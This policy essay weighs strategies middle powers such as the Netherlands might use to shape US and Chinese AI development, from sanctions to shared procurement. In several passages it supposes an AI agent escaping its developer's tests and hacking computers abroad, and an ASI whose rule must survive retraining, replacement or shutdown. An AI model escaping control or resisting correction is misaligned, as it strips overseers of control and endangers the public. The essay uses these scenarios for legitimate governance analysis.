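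Other governments could still use it. For example, a health ministry could ask to see the outside auditor's findings before it buys a model. Washington would find it hard to call this foreign interference, because the company would be showing a customer the results of a check it had accepted at the White House. Governments could similarly cite the industry's support for pacing when they ask for outside evaluators.

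Harsher measures would probably break this alliance. Companies that favour pacing want their competitors, including Chinese ones, to slow down with them. An embargo that cut off Anthropic's chips would turn one of the coalition's best-placed supporters against it. Employees might also be less willing to speak out if their critics could accuse them of helping foreign governments punish American companies.

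### What can third parties offer?

A neutral inspector could make verification less threatening by confirming that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit without telling the other side what else it had seen there. It would be hard to find inspectors whom both powers trust, since most governments with the necessary expertise are American allies. Each power could choose half of the inspecting countries, as the two sides did for the commission that supervised the 1953 Korean armistice. But the American-led command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors of abusing their role and ended inspections in South Korea in 1956.

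An offer to verify a halt will not persuade a power that does not want to stop. In the mid-1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had already suspended its tests and welcomed the offer. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and turned it down. Washington would probably turn down an offer to monitor AI today, though once the offer was made, American officials could no longer argue that nobody could check on China.

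Outside governments could be useful sooner by helping to define what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether the planned hotline would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Huxiu reports that the two governments also disagree about who decides when a threat is serious enough to report, and that China does not want the United States to decide alone. Both might accept a neutral country's definition more easily than a rival's, and Britain could put one on the G20's agenda in 2027.

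Equal treatment is the hardest thing for outside governments to offer convincingly. They could promise not to enforce a limit on one power until the other had accepted it, and to penalise either one if it then raced alone. In the two-player example, that promise would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. But Beijing would doubt that Japan or Estonia would ever impose sanctions on the United States to protect China. The promise would be more believable if members wrote the same safety conditions for every company into their own laws, as the EU has done. A court could then enforce those conditions against an American developer even when the government would prefer not to.

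## Would another strategy serve these governments better?

Governments that use their leverage to push for safer AI development abroad cannot also use it to help their own economies, strengthen their defences or secure access to AI. Critics of pressure think those aims should come first. The strategies they propose are easier to carry out than sanctions, and several would limit the damage from an accident. But none would do much to stop an American or Chinese AI system from escaping control, and some could speed up its development.

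### Leicht's case against pressure

Leicht wrote the fullest criticism in January 2026, addressing it to AI safety advocates, the funders, researchers and campaigners most worried about catastrophic risks. He argues that they treat middle powers mainly as a way to influence Washington, and that this approach fails, does harm and wastes scarce people and money.

Leicht expects diplomacy to fail even more clearly than market rules, which he also doubts. Campaigners had called at the UN for "red lines" that AI must not cross, hoping that leaders would turn to them once AI became a major political issue. Leicht replies that most of the people who decide AI policy had never heard of the red lines, and that the UN cannot impose anything a major power opposes. American politicians easily win votes by refusing foreign instructions, and he thinks a Democratic president would hardly welcome them either.

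He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for admitting how much coercion it would take to change this. But their plan gives a government no way to back out and rewards members that desert, so he calls it an "outright impossible sell".

Leicht also thinks that campaigning for such a plan does damage even if no government adopts it. American opponents accuse safety advocates of importing European and internationalist rules. When campaigners say they are using foreign laws to constrain the United States, they give those opponents evidence and make any later treaty harder to win. In middle powers, campaigners ask governments to use up national bargaining power for the good of the world. Some campaigners have also been reluctant to support new data centres at home, for fear of adding another competitor to the race. Ministers then stop listening to them on other subjects.

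The same people could be protecting their own countries. Leicht expects criminals and terrorists with AI tools to attack rich middle powers early, because these countries' citizens are attractive targets and their governments are slow to prepare. He would speed up defensive technologies and link them to Europe's growing military budgets. He is equally worried about mass poverty. If American AI replaces German workers, the profits go to American companies, and the German government cannot easily tax and redistribute them. Countries that feel they are losing everything might also start wars or cut off chip supplies.

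Events since January have weakened parts of this case. Twenty governments signed the Call for Control, and Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for global standards too, so safety is harder to dismiss as a European idea. But none of these governments has risked trade or supplies for AI safety, so Leicht's prediction about what would happen if they did is still untested.

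### Building shared capacity

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea build and buy AI together, so that no foreign supplier can dictate to them. They would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, testing and data centres, while each country would decide how its own hospitals or railways used the results. They would adapt existing models where that was cheap and secure, and concentrate on AI for factories and critical services.

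Public purchasing would pay for much of this. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, while the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for a planned group of large AI data centres. Governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in fields such as telecommunications and robotics, and let suppliers from partner countries compete for it. Companies can borrow against guaranteed orders. A country that stopped contributing would lose access to the shared computers and contracts, which would give it a reason to stay even without the threat of punishment.

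The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, puts more emphasis on reaching the frontier. Its *Capability club* proposes that middle powers pool research on new kinds of AI, share access to their data centres and offer the results to poorer countries. Joint rules would come later, because ECFR judges that most middle powers care more about innovation than regulation. The signatures on the Call for Control partly support this judgement. Of the six countries ECFR names as partners for the EU, only Australia and Canada signed at the launch.

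Leicht himself has moved towards the view that allies should build their own frontier models. After Washington's order took Fable 5 offline in June, he argued in *The Moonshot* that allies had been collateral damage of an American domestic decision, and that nobody had yet tried real sovereign AI. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models would by default get all the risks and few of the benefits. His interviewer, Tom Reed, reports that Leicht wants allied democracies to spend about $500 billion over four years on building such models. That is $125 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the combined output of the signatories, the rest of the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea. The annual sum is only about a sixth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

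*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* gives a more optimistic view of the cost. It concludes that the computers such countries already have, plan to build or could soon build would probably be enough for frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. Talent is less of an obstacle, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China.

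### Helping the United States, for a price

The research organisation Forethought expects that American companies will probably build ASI and that the United States will then dominate everyone else. So it proposes that allies help the United States beat China and, in return, demand guaranteed access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. The allies would host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

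Access might not protect the allies from a country with ASI, so the plan has a second stage. If they saw the United States heading for total dominance, they would ask for a pause or slowdown. They would also ask that any future ASI be designed to refuse orders to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The plan would not limit how rich the United States could become.

Forethought acknowledges that a binding promise would have to survive attempts to retrain the AI, replace it, switch it off or bomb its data centres. In effect, the United States would permanently hand military and political power to the AI. To confirm the promise, inspectors would have to judge whether anyone could still overpower the AI, as well as check how developers trained it.

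A more basic weakness is that the promise protects against losing control only if developers can make an ASI follow a rule permanently, and the danger arises because they may not be able to. If the system escaped, it might ignore the rule about other countries along with its other rules. If it did follow the rule, nobody could correct a mistake in how the developers had written it.

The threat to side with China is doubtful too, because American export controls already cover much of the equipment the allies would be offering. Even if the allies won access to the best American models, they could then come under pressure to drop their own safety tests. Chatham House warns that a country aligned with a leading power may have to adopt that power's standards and regulations.

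### Preparing for several futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that the best strategy depends on two unknowns: how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap alternatives. Instead of relying on one forecast, the paper combines these unknowns into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

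In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Washington keeps the best models for itself and a few favoured partners. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic extended access to Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries and the American order cut them off less than two weeks later. A middle power's best hope may then be to supply something the United States needs.

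A position in the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario, so the authors recommend acquiring one before it is clear which scenario will occur. They also advise governments to gather information, keep their options open and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large bet that succeeded.

The size of the gap also matters for safety. If it is large, only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems, so inspectors have few places to watch. If it is small, dangerous abilities soon reach models that anyone can download, and protecting hospitals and power grids becomes more urgent than watching particular companies. A government that tracked the gap could shift its effort accordingly. But hedging only works if the country has time to react, and it might have none if an AI improved itself quickly.

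### Would any of them prevent an escape?

The table shows what each strategy would probably change if an AI agent escaped from an American company's tests and started breaking into computers in other countries.

| Strategy | Chance of an escape | Damage in a middle power | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against misuse (Leicht) | Little change | Lower, unless the system outmatches the defences | Little change |
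| Shared purchasing and industrial AI (Brookings) | Little change | Lower, if services can switch suppliers | Slightly faster |
| Shared frontier models (ECFR, Leicht's later plan) | Probably higher | Lower, if the shared models help with defence | Faster |
| Helping the United States (Forethought) | Higher, unless a slowdown is part of the deal | Lower, if allies get the best defensive tools | Faster |
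| Preparing for several futures (Winter-Levy) | Depends on how governments later use their position | Lower | Little change |
| Pressure on the leading powers | Lower if it succeeds | No direct protection | Slower if it succeeds |

Leicht's defences would help here even though he designed them to stop human attackers. Repairing the flaws in a hospital's software makes it harder for both criminals and runaway agents to hack. The protection ends once an AI system can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

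A new frontier laboratory in Europe or Asia would be one more place where an accident could start. It might be more careful than its American competitors, and it would train experts who could judge foreign models, but it would also be under pressure to catch up. Governments competing to host data centres would add to the haste. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that opening a year late would cost an American facility more than even a doubling of electricity prices, which gives every host country a reason to approve projects quickly.

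Forethought lists more racing and possibly earlier superintelligence among the drawbacks of its plan. A larger American lead could in principle let the US government be more cautious, but in September Trump cited the country's existing lead while promising not to slow down.

### The replies

People who favour pressure answer that a country cannot prepare for the worst outcomes. Good cybersecurity and a strong economy are little use against an ASI that kills everyone, or against a superpower that uses one to rule the world. Leicht notes that some advocates therefore consider preventing extinction every government's first national interest. He replies that nobody has had much success persuading governments of this. That may be true, but the advocates could still be right.

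A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a Dutch minister thinks there is a 10% chance that ASI will kill everyone, and that a pressure campaign has a 2% chance of halving that risk. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which in a population of 18 million is equivalent to saving 18,000 lives. If a resilience programme would save fewer people for the same effort, the minister should choose pressure, despite its 98% chance of failure. If she puts the danger at 0.1% instead, the campaign is equivalent to saving only 180 lives, and resilience is probably the better choice.

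If a failed campaign hardened American opposition and raised the danger from 10% to 10.1%, this would cancel nearly all of the benefit, because failure is so likely. So for someone who takes extinction seriously, Leicht's claim that pressure does harm matters much more than his claim that it rarely works. His main evidence of harm is the hostility that American advocates already face. Harsh sanctions would probably provoke such a backlash, but a Dutch rule about testing hospital software seems unlikely to.

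Another reply is that governments can gain strength for selfish reasons and use it for safety afterwards. Leicht accepts this near the end of his essay, writing that middle powers in a strong position might influence AI development again. Forethought counts pressure for a pause among the benefits of strengthening middle powers. *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj's response to Leicht's call for sovereign AI, proposes that middle powers first combine their leverage as suppliers to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition held, its members could use it for something more ambitious, such as the shared frontier laboratory guywj has in mind, but they could equally use it to ask for safety tests.

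Timing is the main problem with this reply. The EU's first large AI data centres should open around mid-2028, and Japan's Noetra project expects its robotics model around fiscal year 2030. By then the leading powers may have automated much of their own research. Governments may also change their minds as they grow stronger, because one that had spent billions on a frontier laboratory would have reasons to oppose a limit on training.

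Gabriel Alfour, who published the sanctions plan, concedes that one country can hardly lead such a fight alone now. Oladimeji, replying to Leicht's critique on an online forum, argues that governments need not choose between national and global work. In his example, a Nigerian official who understands how AI systems fail can better protect Nigerians and will also have more to contribute to international negotiations.

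### The Dutch choice

The Netherlands signed the Call for Control, belongs to Pax Silica, applies the EU's AI Act and is home to ASML, so it could plausibly follow any of these strategies.

The Netherlands' bargaining position is weaker than ASML's monopoly suggests. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, the researcher Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–2024 talks on selling ASML's machines to China. The Americans could have imposed their own rules on ASML from the start. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of the American interviewees mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it controls something the other side cannot easily replace, would lose less than the other side from a cut-off, and could withstand retaliation elsewhere. The Netherlands meets the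 first condition but probably not the other two.

The Dutch also received little in return for their cooperation. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future* puts the lost sales to China in the billions of dollars. If their 2023 agreement with Washington promised any access to American AI, it did not prevent Dutch users from losing access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

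The strategies conflict most over how to use ASML. Under Forethought's plan, the Dutch would promise the United States a steady supply of ASML's machines in return for access to frontier AI, so they could not threaten to stop deliveries over safety without breaking the bargain. Brookings would have them renounce such threats entirely, while a sanctions coalition would need them to carry the threats out. The strategies also compete, to a lesser extent, for money, since funds spent on a frontier laboratory would not be available to protect the Dutch power grid.

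Many of the other measures can be combined. The government can strengthen its hospitals and water defences against AI attacks without anyone's permission, and would benefit whatever developers in California or Hangzhou do. If it agreed on joint purchasing with Japan and South Korea, the three could buy only from developers that share independent test results. This condition would apply equally to Dutch, American and Chinese suppliers, and would be much harder to portray as an attack on the United States than an embargo would be. A shared data centre could be used to examine foreign models as well as train new ones. Nordic and Baltic ministers have already begun to combine these aims. At the meeting where Norway announced its safety priority, they adopted a statement on reducing their countries' dependence on a few digital suppliers, Nordic Defence Sector reported.

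The Dutch could also broaden their request for access to include prompt reports of escaped AI agents and places for their own experts in safety tests, as well as the right to buy American models. Dutch hospitals need those reports anyway, and Washington would give up far less by providing them than by accepting a limit on training.

An embargo is the only measure that conflicts with the others. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's deliveries, it would risk losing the American chips and models its shared projects depend on, and its Japanese and South Korean partners might leave to protect their own supplies. A Dutch government that wants to keep the option open should avoid committing to supply ASML's machines and decide in advance what evidence of danger would justify abandoning the rest of its AI strategy.
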